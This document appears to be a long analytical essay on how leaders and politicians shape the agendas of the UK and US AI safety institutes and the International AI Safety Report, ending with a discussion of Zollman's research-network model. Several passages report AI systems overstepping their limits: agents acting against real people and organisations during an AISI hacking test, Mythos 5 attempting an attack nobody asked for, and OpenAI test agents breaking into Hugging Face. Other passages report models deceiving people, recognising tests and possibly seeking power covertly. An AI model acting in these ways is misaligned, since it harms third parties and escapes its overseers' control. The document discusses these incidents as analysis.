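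The nonprofit appeared within weeks. On 15 June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from AISI's Alignment Team had joined Timaeus, a small organisation working on alignment theory, to form a group called Sequent. Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that the group changed its name to Resolution two weeks after the launch because another new company was also called Sequent.

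Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of the Alignment Team left with Irving and are among Resolution's founders, and more of the team's researchers have joined them. Pfau coauthored the debate safety case with Irving. Resolution plans to pursue debate among other approaches, so the topic has moved there along with some of the people who knew most about it.

The founders expect to attract excellent theorists partly because of their scientific leaders' "strong reputations". AISI is an obvious place for them to recruit, and they admit that hiring the same people as everyone else may worsen the shortage of experienced alignment researchers.

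Resolution can afford to compete. According to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, its first funder has promised $108 million, and another $52 million if Resolution hires well enough and needs the computing power. The full grant is worth about £120 million, nearly twice AISI's annual budget, and Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff in two years. AISI has to divide its budget between alignment and several other subjects, including hacking, biology and crime.

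Irving's exact leaving date is unclear. In his farewell he gave it only as "soon", and AISI still listed him as chief scientist in mid-2026. No successor is named in his farewell or in the titles of AISI's blog posts up to late October. Irving invited experienced candidates to apply for his job, and in October the institute was still collecting expressions of interest from possible research directors.

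Leung's departure was more gradual. On 23 September the Cabinet Office announced that she would leave both her full-time posts at the end of the month for personal reasons. She became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) names Ollie Ilott as the taskforce's head. Leung can still advise on strategy, but she no longer manages AISI's technical work day to day.

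Adam Beaumont, the former chief AI officer of GCHQ, had been AISI's interim director since at least 2025, but by the end of November 2026 its directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Summerfield was still a research director in mid-2026, which gives the persuasion work more continuity than the work on debate.

### Before and after

As a rough comparison, the table counts posts on AISI's blog in the five months up to the end of May 2026 and in the nearly five months that followed.

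| | January to May 2026 | June to 26 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 22 | 19 |
| Red Team | 3 | 3 |
| Engineering | 2 | 3 |
| Human Influence | 1 | 1 |
| Model Transparency | 1 | 0 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 0 | 2 |
| Announcements about the organisation | 5 | 4 |
| Other or no label | 10 | 6 |

The total fell slightly, but the differences are far too small to mean much. Many posts have no team label, and a post may report a year's work or announce a partnership. Most of the research published by October must have begun while Irving was at the institute, so the second column partly reflects his time there.

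Only two posts appeared between 24 July and 27 September 2026, compared with at least four in the same weeks of 2025. Irving's departure probably doesn't explain the drop, because AISI had other problems that summer. It moved to the Cabinet Office and temporarily lost access to new American models, and one of the two posts disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine hacking test.

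This incident seems to have changed the institute's work more visibly than any departure. In October AISI reported on making its tests more secure, and then published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an attack nobody had asked for. Why a model would do this had mostly interested alignment researchers, but it became an urgent practical problem for the people running the tests, and any chief scientist would have had to respond to it.

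The vacancies suggest that alignment work will continue, perhaps in a different form. AISI's *Current openings at AI Security Institute* listed eight openings in October. Four were general calls for expressions of interest and four were specific jobs:

- an engineering lead for the Human Influence team
- a software engineer for chemical and biological risks
- a researcher or engineer to test AI systems for misalignment
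- someone to lead work on the risks of AI agents, within the Alignment Team

The Alignment Team therefore survived the loss of several members. The new post sounds closer to the problems of today's AI agents than to debate theory, but a job title is weak evidence of a change in direction. The institute may not have filled the theoretical posts yet, or it may have decided that Resolution can do the theoretical work better.

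Grants will probably change most slowly. AISI had chosen its 60 alignment projects before Irving announced that he was leaving, and the researchers work at universities and other outside bodies, so they can continue whoever is chief scientist. For a year or two, the grants may therefore reflect the institute's 2025 priorities more closely than its own staff's work does.

### The letter of 29 November

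The best evidence of AISI's priorities under its new leaders is the four-page letter de Zoete and Burnikell sent to Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026. The passages Burnham read out are about controlling increasingly capable systems. The directors told him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, which was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this process would go and whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement.

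Press reports made the letter sound more alarming. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters story, attributes to the letter the claim that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". The transcript Byrne published shows that Burnham added these words himself after reading out the passage.

But according to the same Reuters story, the directors wrote that existing safety methods have significant limitations and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". Resolution's founders had made a very similar argument when they launched their organisation. Irving's central worry therefore remained near the top of AISI's advice after he left, under two directors who are not alignment researchers.

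It is impossible to tell from the letter whether the directors' concern came from Irving. They may have kept a concern that he helped to establish at the institute, or they may have reached the same view because of what happened in 2026, including the incident in AISI's own tests. Many others shared the concern, and Burnham told the committee that people at the AI companies were worried too and had called for intervention.

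The letter also had immediate political effects, which research papers rarely have. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports Burnham's call for other countries to unite behind human control of AI. He also told the committee that the independent experts who check developers could work inside the developers' laboratories. If other governments agree, AISI could gain a larger mandate based partly on its own advice. Scientists and ministers can therefore influence each other, though ministers still decide whether to act.

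A letter about the importance of control doesn't show how many people will work on it. AISI could respond with more tests of current models, more theory or more grants, which would be quite different agendas. In the months since Irving's announcement, the institute has kept publishing, recruiting and advising the prime minister without its most prominent alignment researcher. It is too early to tell whether the quality of its research has changed, or whether it will continue to work on debate. The next round of the Alignment Project should be more informative, because some of the people who ran the first round now work for Resolution.

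## The US institute through repeated changes of leader, 2024 to 2026

The US institute's main work, testing advanced AI models for risks to national security, has continued through every change of leader since 2024. Technical staff may keep the work going whoever is director, but the Biden and Trump administrations also both wanted this testing, so its survival doesn't show what happens when staff and politicians disagree.

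### Kelly and Christiano

Elizabeth Kelly became the institute's first director in February 2024. She had been a special assistant to the president for economic policy (Cooper, 2024, *Elizabeth Kelly Appointed Director of NIST US AI Safety Institute*). In April, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Paul Christiano head of AI safety (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

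Christiano's technical expertise complemented Kelly's knowledge of the White House. He had written the debate paper with Irving and led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and started a project to test companies' models. That project became METR, an independent testing group.

The institute is housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), Christiano would design and run tests of advanced models, mainly for abilities that could threaten national security. He would also help write guidance on running such tests and reducing the risks, but the job description did not include alignment research.

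### The threatened resignations

Before Christiano's appointment was official, VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over it. They feared for the institute's objectivity because of his links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, which gives priority to humanity's long-term future. Raimondo reportedly made the choice herself, and one source complained that the hiring process was rushed.

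VentureBeat's story relies on two anonymous sources, and readers soon questioned it. VentureBeat didn't say how many people had threatened to resign. It said the sources had direct knowledge of the situation but didn't say whether they worked at NIST, which employees might have wanted to hide. It included no comment from Raimondo, Kelly or Christiano, and didn't report that anyone had resigned. Some staff probably did object, but the story offers too little evidence to establish that there was a revolt.

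Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, could see both sides. He told VentureBeat that President Biden had asked NIST, in his executive order on AI, to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for this. Christiano is a computer scientist, so his qualifications were presumably in testing models rather than in weapons.

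But Kaushik also understood why NIST's scientists were apprehensive. They specialise in careful measurement, and the new institute had to test for risks that were still hypothetical. Kaushik said Raimondo should reconsider the appointment if it drove out some of NIST's own "superstar scientists".

Studies of university hiring are mostly about whom a star attracts. When a government puts a new institute inside an older agency, a star may also drive away existing staff, especially if they doubt that the star's field is rigorous.

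### Whether Christiano left

Christiano stayed at the institute much longer than any of its directors. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and accounts of his government job at that time conflict:

- The OpenAI Foundation announced that he "is a Senior Tech Advisor" at the institute and had worked there under two administrations.
- Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) puts the adviser's job in the past tense.
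- Financial News (2026) reported that he had left the institute but still advised a government safety office under the Commerce Department, which may well be the same body.

The Foundation's version is the most credible because it says that Christiano, as a government adviser, would take no part in matters involving OpenAI or in any model evaluations. He wouldn't have needed to promise this if he had left. He therefore seems to have moved from head of AI safety to adviser at some unknown date, and to have remained an adviser until at least September 2026.

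But testing models is the institute's main work, and he can no longer take part in it. Any influence he had over the tests should therefore have ended that month, even if he is still on the staff.

### The changes at the top

| Head of the institute | Period | Earlier career | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | February 2024 to February 2025 | White House economic adviser | Left soon after Trump took office |
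| Collin Burns | A few days in April 2026 | Researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic | The administration chose someone else |
| Chris Fall | April to July 2026 | Government science official | Resigned |
| Arvind Raman (acting) | From July 2026 | University dean of engineering | No permanent successor by November |

It is unclear who ran the institute day to day in the 14 months between Kelly and Burns. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* counts Fall as the third chief to leave in about a year, but names only Burns and Fall.

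Kelly left within weeks of Trump's return to office. By then, Insurance Journal reported, Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had given the institute much of its work.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "Safety" from the institute's name. NIST (2025) described this as a reform under Trump's direction. The renamed centre would be industry's main government contact for testing and joint research on commercial AI. Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", but he still wanted the centre to evaluate AI systems and keep them secure.

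Burns's removal is the clearest case of politicians overruling a choice of leader. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the Commerce Department had picked Burns but chose Fall while Burns was still onboarding. Duncan, in *Sources*, a Washington Post story, reported that the White House had pushed Burns out after four days in the job. Both accounts could be true, since new employees often spend their first days onboarding, but the department's version sounds much less like a dismissal.

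Straight Arrow News attributes the decision to Burns's ties to Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had declared the company a "supply chain risk". If so, the experience that would have helped Burns test the companies' models also made him unacceptable to the White House. He was the only one of the four heads who had worked as a researcher at an AI company.

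Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a research nonprofit, according to MeriTalk. He resigned in July 2026 after about three months. In Axios' *Scoop*, a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary. But in its April statement, which Mitchell quoted, the department had called Fall the "next Director" and praised his scientific leadership, without suggesting that his stay would be short.

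The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) notes that Fall left after the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's new models because of their hacking abilities. There is no evidence that he resigned over the controls.

Raman took over as acting director three weeks after becoming head of NIST, so he had to run the institute alongside the rest of the agency. He had come from Purdue University (NIST, 2026).

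### Who runs it now

In July the Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the institute still had none in November. Raman was the last acting director the department had announced, but much of the control seems to have moved to the White House.

Reuters, citing a report by The Information, named the two White House officials whom Lutnick had invited to help manage the institute: Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick invited them about six months before the October report, around the time Burns left and Fall arrived. If the report is right, Fall may never have had sole charge of the institute.

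The White House also planned to move three senior officials from the institute to its own staff, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The report didn't name the officials, and it is unclear whether they have moved.

By then the institute had taken its third name, CAISSI. By the end of September 2026, NIST had also retitled its general page on AI *Super intelligence* (2017), but the page still linked to the agency's AI Risk Management Framework. A new name is therefore poor evidence that the agenda has changed.

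### What survived and who ordered it

| Work | When it began | Who wanted it | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for national-security risks | Under Kelly | Both administrations | Continued |
| Agreements to test unreleased models | Under Kelly | Both administrations | Expanded from two companies to five |
| Guidance and standards | Under Kelly | Both administrations | Continued, with strong White House support |
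| Cooperation with foreign institutes | Under Kelly | Raimondo | Unclear |
| Assessments of Chinese models | After the 2025 renaming | The Trump administration | House bills would make them a legal duty |
| Publication of research | Under Kelly | Unclear | Stopped by November |

The institute's agreements with companies are the best evidence of continuity. Under Kelly, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test models before release. By July 2026, it was also working with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Quartz, 2026). The tests looked for weaknesses that America's adversaries could use to develop chemical or biological weapons or to corrupt companies' training data.

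The Trump administration gave the companies a further reason to cooperate. In a June 2026 executive order, the White House requested early access to AI models, FedScoop reported. The institute's staff may have kept the agreements going through the changes of director, but they were doing what the president wanted.

The institute also began work on guidance early. NIST lists draft guidance for developers on evaluating and reducing risks among the institute's early announcements, along with a July 2024 meeting with the European Commission. Kratsios later wanted more emphasis on standards. MeriTalk reported that he told Congress the institute should concentrate on "what NIST is really good at".

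Kaushik had made a similar point in 2024, on behalf of scientists worried about Christiano's appointment. The White House and some of NIST's career scientists may therefore want similar things from the institute, which makes it harder to tell whose preferences are shaping the work on standards.

It is unclear who decided that the institute should stop publishing. Without its publications, outsiders can no longer check how good its tests are or notice when staff start work on something new.

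In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across the government. The institute's parent, the Commerce Department, was among the participants, but NDTV noted that the institute was not, although an AI testing body would have been an obvious member. The institute could still contribute through the department.

Nothing in the table clearly began under Burns or Fall. Burns had no time to start anything. Fall had about as long as good managers of Italian benefits offices needed to improve them, but he would also have had to find money and researchers for any new programme.

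### Christiano's interests and the four tests

Testing models for dangerous abilities closely matches Christiano's earlier work, since he had started the project that became METR. The timing is less informative because the institute was only five months old when he arrived, so almost everything it did came afterwards.

The topic fails the other two tests. Biden called for work on weapons risks in an executive order before Christiano was appointed, and Britain's institute was already testing unreleased models by February 2024. Raimondo probably chose him because the institute had to do this work. He may have greatly improved the weapons-risk tests, but he wasn't needed to put them on the agenda.

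Work on loss of human control over AI would be better evidence of Christiano's influence, because he cares about that risk and the Trump administration's plans for the institute didn't emphasise it. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. One reason is that developers train AI agents to maximise reward, which could teach the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing.

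He was more worried by November. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he also wanted companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen.

Yet after more than two years with Christiano on the staff, the institute's reported work was still mostly about weapons, security and standards. It may have done more on loss of control than outsiders know, and some hacking tests also help show whether an AI system could escape its developers' control. Christiano also may not have pushed for more work on loss of control. He wrote in September that he "now" believed the danger could be very near, which suggests he had been less worried earlier.

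Irving and Christiano had similar research interests, and both joined a government institute in April 2024. Britain's AISI became a major funder of alignment research, but the US institute apparently did not. This is probably because AISI had a far larger budget and ministers who left its scientists plenty of choice, while the US institute had little money and a succession of politicians with firm ideas about its purpose.

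Two people are too few to prove this, and Irving may simply have been better at persuading officials. But the comparison suggests that a star's research interests are a poor guide to an institute's agenda unless you also know how much freedom the institute has.

### Politicians or staff

There is a strong case that politicians set the agenda. Raimondo reportedly chose Christiano, Lutnick changed the institute's name and purpose, and the White House reportedly removed Burns and planned to take three senior officials for itself. These decisions had little to do with research results. Burns's few days in office also show that research experience does not protect a leader whose former employer is in dispute with the administration.

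The institute's continued work is evidence that its staff mattered. It added three companies to its testing programme despite long periods without a settled leader, so somebody below the director must have kept the tests running. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who wants to give the institute a permanent basis in law, said it had performed "many of the same functions" under both administrations.

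The administration may have planned the move to the White House because it values the three officials' expertise, or because it wants tighter control over what they do.

It would be much better evidence of staff influence if staff had kept a topic going after politicians lost interest in it. Britain's AISI may have done this when it expanded its work on loss of control after ministers told it to concentrate on security, but there is no known American equivalent. For now, it seems most plausible that politicians choose the US institute's subjects and technical staff decide much of how to study them. The directors since Kelly have probably had less influence than either group, mainly because they had so little time.

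This view is best supported on the institute's choice of subjects, because there are public orders and announcements about it. The influence of technical staff on methods is partly a guess, because the institute has published so little recently.

### What the House bills would change

Two proposals in the House of Representatives in 2026 would put the institute's duties into law but leave its director dependent on the Commerce Secretary. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft circulated in June, would have the secretary appoint the director. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) summarises the institute's main duties as developing voluntary standards, reducing national-security risks and monitoring foreign competitors. The draft also lists labelling AI-generated content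 and helping other agencies test AI systems.

It would authorise $100 million a year for three years, FedScoop reported, slightly more than AISI's current budget. Congress would still have to provide the money. Kratsios had told Obernolte in January that the institute "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

A separate, more modest bill went before the House Science Committee later in June, and the committee approved it unanimously (Roll Call, 2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year and rename the institute the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

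The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) gives more detail about the director's post. The secretary, acting through the head of NIST, would have to appoint someone with suitable experience, but the text sets no fixed term and doesn't limit the reasons for dismissal. It would also let the secretary appoint up to 15 technical experts outside the usual hiring rules, on salaries no higher than the vice president's. This would help the institute compete for researchers, although the director would not have the power to appoint them.

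The director would have some discretion, including over which additional AI systems to assess and whether to publish the results. They could also advise the National Security Council without going through the Commerce Department. A scientist who held the post for several years could use these powers to shape the agenda, but the secretary could still replace that person within months.

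## Yoshua Bengio and the International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio is probably more eminent than any scientist who has worked at the British or American institutes, but he has less direct power than most of them. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on advanced AI that governments agreed to support at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. The post doesn't let him assign staff to a topic, award grants or test a model. He can influence which risks the report covers and what its writers conclude about them, but more than 100 other people contribute to it. Bengio also publishes a great deal under his own name, so we can compare his views with the report, which governments, companies and other scientists have reviewed.

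### How the report is made

The British government chose Bengio as chair, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Staff from AISI and Mila, the Quebec AI institute to which Bengio belongs, act as the secretariat. Britain has agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries find a long-term international home for the report (UK government, 2025).

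The rules give Bengio, as chair, a lot of power. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), he has the final say on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. He also appoints the senior advisers. An Expert Advisory Panel, nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD, comments on drafts and meets at least twice for each report. Bengio chairs the panel and decides if its members can't agree. Anyone who still objects to the near-final version can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix, but the panel has no veto.

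Those rules formally covered only the interim report of May 2024 and the first full report of January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a similar process for the second full report, published in February 2026. Outside specialists read early drafts, then the panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups commented on a combined draft. The writers made changes "where appropriate". They say the panel gave only technical feedback and that they had full discretion over the content.

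Bengio appointed some people who share his fears and some who do not. His senior advisers have included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who share them, and Arvind Narayanan, who has argued that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread slowly. Narayanan's coauthor Sayash Kapoor helped write both full reports.

The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), had a one-page section headed "Differing views". The contents pages of the two later reports list no such section. Its absence is weak evidence that panel members agreed more by then. They may instead have won changes to the wording and not needed a formal objection, or thought a footnote wasn't worth the trouble.

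### Which risks it covers

Loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, is one of Bengio's main worries. Its inclusion in the report is poor evidence of his influence because the governments at Bletchley Park had already named "issues of control" in their declaration. The amount of space it gets is more informative, and the table measures this using the page numbers in each report's contents.

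| | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks with their own section | 13 | 13 | 8 |
| Pages on those risks | 22 | 87 | 51 |
| Pages on loss of control | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Loss of control as a share | 14% | 11% | 16% |

Loss of control never dominated the report, but its share rose in 2026 because Bengio and his colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", or risks that arise from the most capable AI. They dropped the sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment and other topics. Loss of control then had the longest of the eight sections, but only by a page.

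The change suits Bengio's priorities, but he wrote that it followed "extensive consultation" and would avoid overlap with a new UN scientific panel. The advisory panel had also influenced the scope from the start, and Bengio thanked its members in the interim report for "initially shaping" it.

Supporters of the 2026 report did not all have the same priorities. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw tied AI safety in poorer countries to inclusion and called fair access to computing power and data essential. The 2025 report's section on the global divide in AI research does not appear in the 2026 report. Vaishnaw was not criticising the report, but his foreword suggests that a different chair, or a panel with more power, might have chosen other questions.

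### Where Bengio goes further than the text

*AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports Bengio's October 2025 warning that machines with "preservation goals" of their own could threaten humanity with extinction within ten years. Four months later, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control and that its likelihood, nature and timing were uncertain. The first full report, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), had been just as careful. Its summary says that some experts consider loss of control within the next several years implausible, some consider it likely, and others see it as a modest risk that deserves attention because of its severity.

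A similar gap appeared on the day the 2026 report came out. Bengio told the news site Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" (*The ball is in policymakers' hands*). The report does say that models had begun to deceive people and to recognise when they were being tested. But it adds that researchers had mostly seen rudimentary forms of this in laboratories, and that the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

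Bengio has criticised companies' motives for developing AI agents, which can act with little human supervision. He said at Davos in 2025 that agents were "where they can make the fast buck" (Fortune, 2026). The 2026 report also treats agents as riskier than other AI systems, because people have less chance to step in before something goes wrong. But it does not criticise companies' motives, and it describes long-term autonomous operation as "not yet feasible".

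That judgement soon looked dated. The report used evidence published before December 2025, and in the summer of 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. So it would be unfair to call Bengio's statements after the break-in exaggerations merely because they go beyond the February report.

The report comes closest to Bengio's own research in a short passage on "non-agentic" AI. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a talk from April 2025, Bengio proposed building a "Scientist AI" that tries to understand the world but has no goals of its own. People could then use it to check what less trustworthy agents were about to do. LawZero, the nonprofit he founded that year, is trying to build one. The 2026 report describes the same idea, including its use as an extra layer of oversight.

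Bengio may well be the reason the passage is there. But it is only two sentences long and presents the idea as one of many research directions, alongside others such as better monitoring and safety cases. A different chair might have included it too. The report also lists LawZero among Bengio's affiliations, so readers can take his interest into account.

The 2025 report shows another way for a chair to add a personal judgement. After the writers finished in December 2024, OpenAI announced unexpectedly strong test results for its o3 model. Bengio added a two-page "Chair's note", written partly in the first person. He wrote that the trend could have "profound implications" for AI risks, but acknowledged that there was no evidence yet of o3's real-world effects. Because the note carries his title, readers can tell it apart from the conclusions of the other 95 experts.

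### Objections and replies

Some researchers reject Bengio's central concern. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has called the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence "complete B.S." The 2025 report set out the range of expert opinion on such disagreements without choosing a side. That is fair to the sceptics, but it may frustrate a minister who needs to know which experts are more likely to be right.

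Another objection is that a report about risks makes AI look worse than it is. The International AI Safety Report answers that AI has vast potential benefits, which were outside its scope, and that people can enjoy them safely only if someone manages the risks. This is reasonable as long as readers don't mistake the report for an overall verdict on AI.

A Commerce Department official represented the United States on the panel for the 2025 report, and the UK government's list of panel members still included a lawyer from the department in July 2025. By February 2026, the United States was no longer among the countries the report names. Bengio said that it had commented on earlier drafts but declined to support the final version. It is unclear whether the Trump administration objected to the content. The United States had also just left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization,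 so the administration may have wanted fewer international commitments.

### The chair as campaigner

Bengio sits on the advisory board of AISI, which helps to run his secretariat. He also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI with the journalist Maria Ressa.

LawZero is a more complicated commitment because two governments that fund it, Canada and Germany, also nominate members of the panel that reviews Bengio's report. LawZero started in June 2025 with $30 million from donors including the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy (Fortune, 2025). By September 2026 the two governments had given it CAN$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Nothing suggests that this has affected the report's text, but critics look for links of this kind.

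Bengio became much more outspoken that autumn. He called for controls on AI like those on nuclear weapons and told the UN Security Council that AI companies had "no convincing technical solutions" to the catastrophic risks they acknowledged (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*).

On 8 October he published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. He admitted that he had once played down the dangers because he loved his research. He accepted that there were real reasons to stay at the companies, such as better access to information, but argued that their safety work was not slowing a dangerous race enough. He also rejected the argument that American companies must go fast to beat China. He wrote that LawZero and similar groups lacked time "and people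 like you".

Bengio's letter doesn't show that the 2026 report was biased. He wrote the letter eight months after the report, and the report's text is better evidence of whether it was fair. On most points, the report was more cautious than he was. Any leading expert is also likely to have strong opinions about how dangerous AI is, and a chair without such opinions might not know the subject well enough.

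But in the letter, Bengio went beyond scientific opinion and asked people to change jobs, and his own organisation could benefit if they did. The report's rules require it to be neutral on policy and open about contributors' interests, but they don't restrict what the chair says elsewhere. If Bengio chairs another edition, people who already distrust its conclusions will have an easy reason to dismiss them.

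OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all reviewed the 2026 report, and companies like these have much of the evidence needed for such reports. They may be less willing to help a chair who has urged their safety staff to leave, though staff who do leave may speak more freely.

### What a large panel can change

The UN panel is a useful comparison because Bengio helps to lead it under different arrangements. The General Assembly set it up in August 2025 with 40 expert members. Its first report, in July 2026, covered seven areas, including human rights, culture and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). That is much broader than the International AI Safety Report published five months earlier, so Bengio's interests alone don't determine what such a body studies. But the two reports aren't independent evidence of his influence,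 because he and his colleagues had narrowed the safety report partly to complement the UN panel's.

The February report names three conditions that would make loss of control possible: a capable system, a tendency to misuse that capability and an environment that lets it do so. In September Bengio said that all three had come together in the Hugging Face incident (UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026)). The UN panel defined loss of control more broadly, as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Even so, its brief on the incident did not predict a severe loss of control, so here too the panel was more cautious than Bengio was in his own warnings.

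Bengio had the final say over the International AI Safety Report, so he must have accepted every cautious sentence in it, and the reviewers may not deserve all the credit for its caution. He may simply write more carefully when he speaks for others. He also had good reason to listen to the reviewers, because a report that few governments support is not much use, and any of them can withdraw. The panel's influence may therefore depend more on its members' freedom to leave than on their right to add a footnote.

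Bengio's eminence could also discourage criticism. Life scientists seem reluctant to challenge the stars of their field, and many members of Bengio's panel are officials rather than AI researchers. They may notice that a sentence is politically awkward but hesitate to tell a Turing Award winner that it is technically wrong. The senior advisers, several of whom are eminent themselves, are better placed to do that.

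A panel that mainly comments on drafts probably has more influence over how the report answers its questions than over which questions it covers. Members can easily ask for "will" to be changed to "may", but getting a new chapter added is much harder. Members who want to influence the choice of questions need to be involved before the writing starts, as they were in 2024, and preferably to have a vote on the list of topics.

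Giving the panel more power over the wording would carry a different risk, because governments could then weaken findings they disliked, however good the evidence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed letting an advisory council amend the UN panel's reports by a two-thirds majority. That would limit any one scientist's influence and might persuade more governments to accept the results, but it would carry the same risk.

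## Whether the institutes study the same things

A panel of reviewers can catch a mistake only if some members have tried a different approach. Panels are less likely to include such members in a research monoculture, where most researchers pursue the same few approaches and one error affects them all. An eminent scientist can help create a monoculture, since outsiders seem reluctant to enter a star's field while the star is alive. But even if none has a star, institutes can also end up alike because they share tools, staff and funders.

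### How the better method can be lost

In an invented example, ten institutes want to detect sabotage by AI agents and can choose between two methods. Method A catches 50% of attempts in the long run and method B catches 60%, but nobody knows this yet. Someone tries each method on ten attempts. A catches six and B, through bad luck, catches only four. A method with a true rate of 60% catches four or fewer out of ten about one time in six.

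Each institute then runs 100 more tests with the method it prefers. The table shows each method's combined record, assuming neither good nor bad luck in the new tests.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| First trials | 6 of 10 (60%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Total if all ten institutes use A | 506 of 1,010 (50%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Total if two of the ten use B | 406 of 810 (50%) | 124 of 210 (59%) |

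If every institute follows the early favourite, A, they learn A's true rate almost exactly but never find out that B is better. More tests don't help, because they are all tests of A. If two institutes stay with B, its record soon overtakes A's and the others can switch.

Keeping two institutes on B is a gamble. If B's true rate had been 40%, those two would have missed 20 more attempts in their 200 tests than with A. But since B is better, the ten institutes will catch about 100 more attempts in every 1,000 after switching to it. The gamble is most worthwhile when the institutes expect to use the better method for a long time.

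No single institute has much reason to take this gamble. A director who chose B after the first trials would have to explain to a minister why staff were working on the method with the worse record, but all ten institutes would benefit if B turned out to be better.

### Zollman's model and its critics

The philosopher Kevin Zollman built a computer model of this problem in 2007 and extended it in 2010. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model. Simulated researchers choose between two methods, one slightly better than the other. In each round, every researcher tries the method that looks better to them, 1,000 times in the standard version. They then update their beliefs using their own results and those of the researchers they are linked to.

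Zollman compared a ring, in which each researcher sees the results of two neighbours, with a network in which everyone sees all the results. The fully connected researchers agreed sooner but were more likely to settle on the worse method. A run of unlucky results could turn all of them away from the better method at once, leaving nobody to collect evidence in its favour. In the ring, the same results reached only a few researchers, and the others kept testing the better method.

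Zollman concluded that research communities need "transient diversity", meaning disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test the rival methods and then ends. Either stubbornness or isolation among researchers can produce this. But researchers who were both stubborn and isolated could still be divided when the simulation stopped after 10,000 rounds.

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with a much wider range of settings and found that isolation rarely helped. In Zollman's version, the two methods succeeded 50% and 50.1% of the time. With ten researchers, the ring's accuracy advantage fell below two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%.

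Isolation also made large groups much slower. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring always found the better method, and the connected network found it 99.12% of the time. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected network.

Sharing less information helps only when there are few researchers, little data and two methods of almost equal merit. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues prefer other remedies that don't require researchers to ignore good data, such as having some people keep exploring the less popular method or demanding more evidence before anyone drops it.

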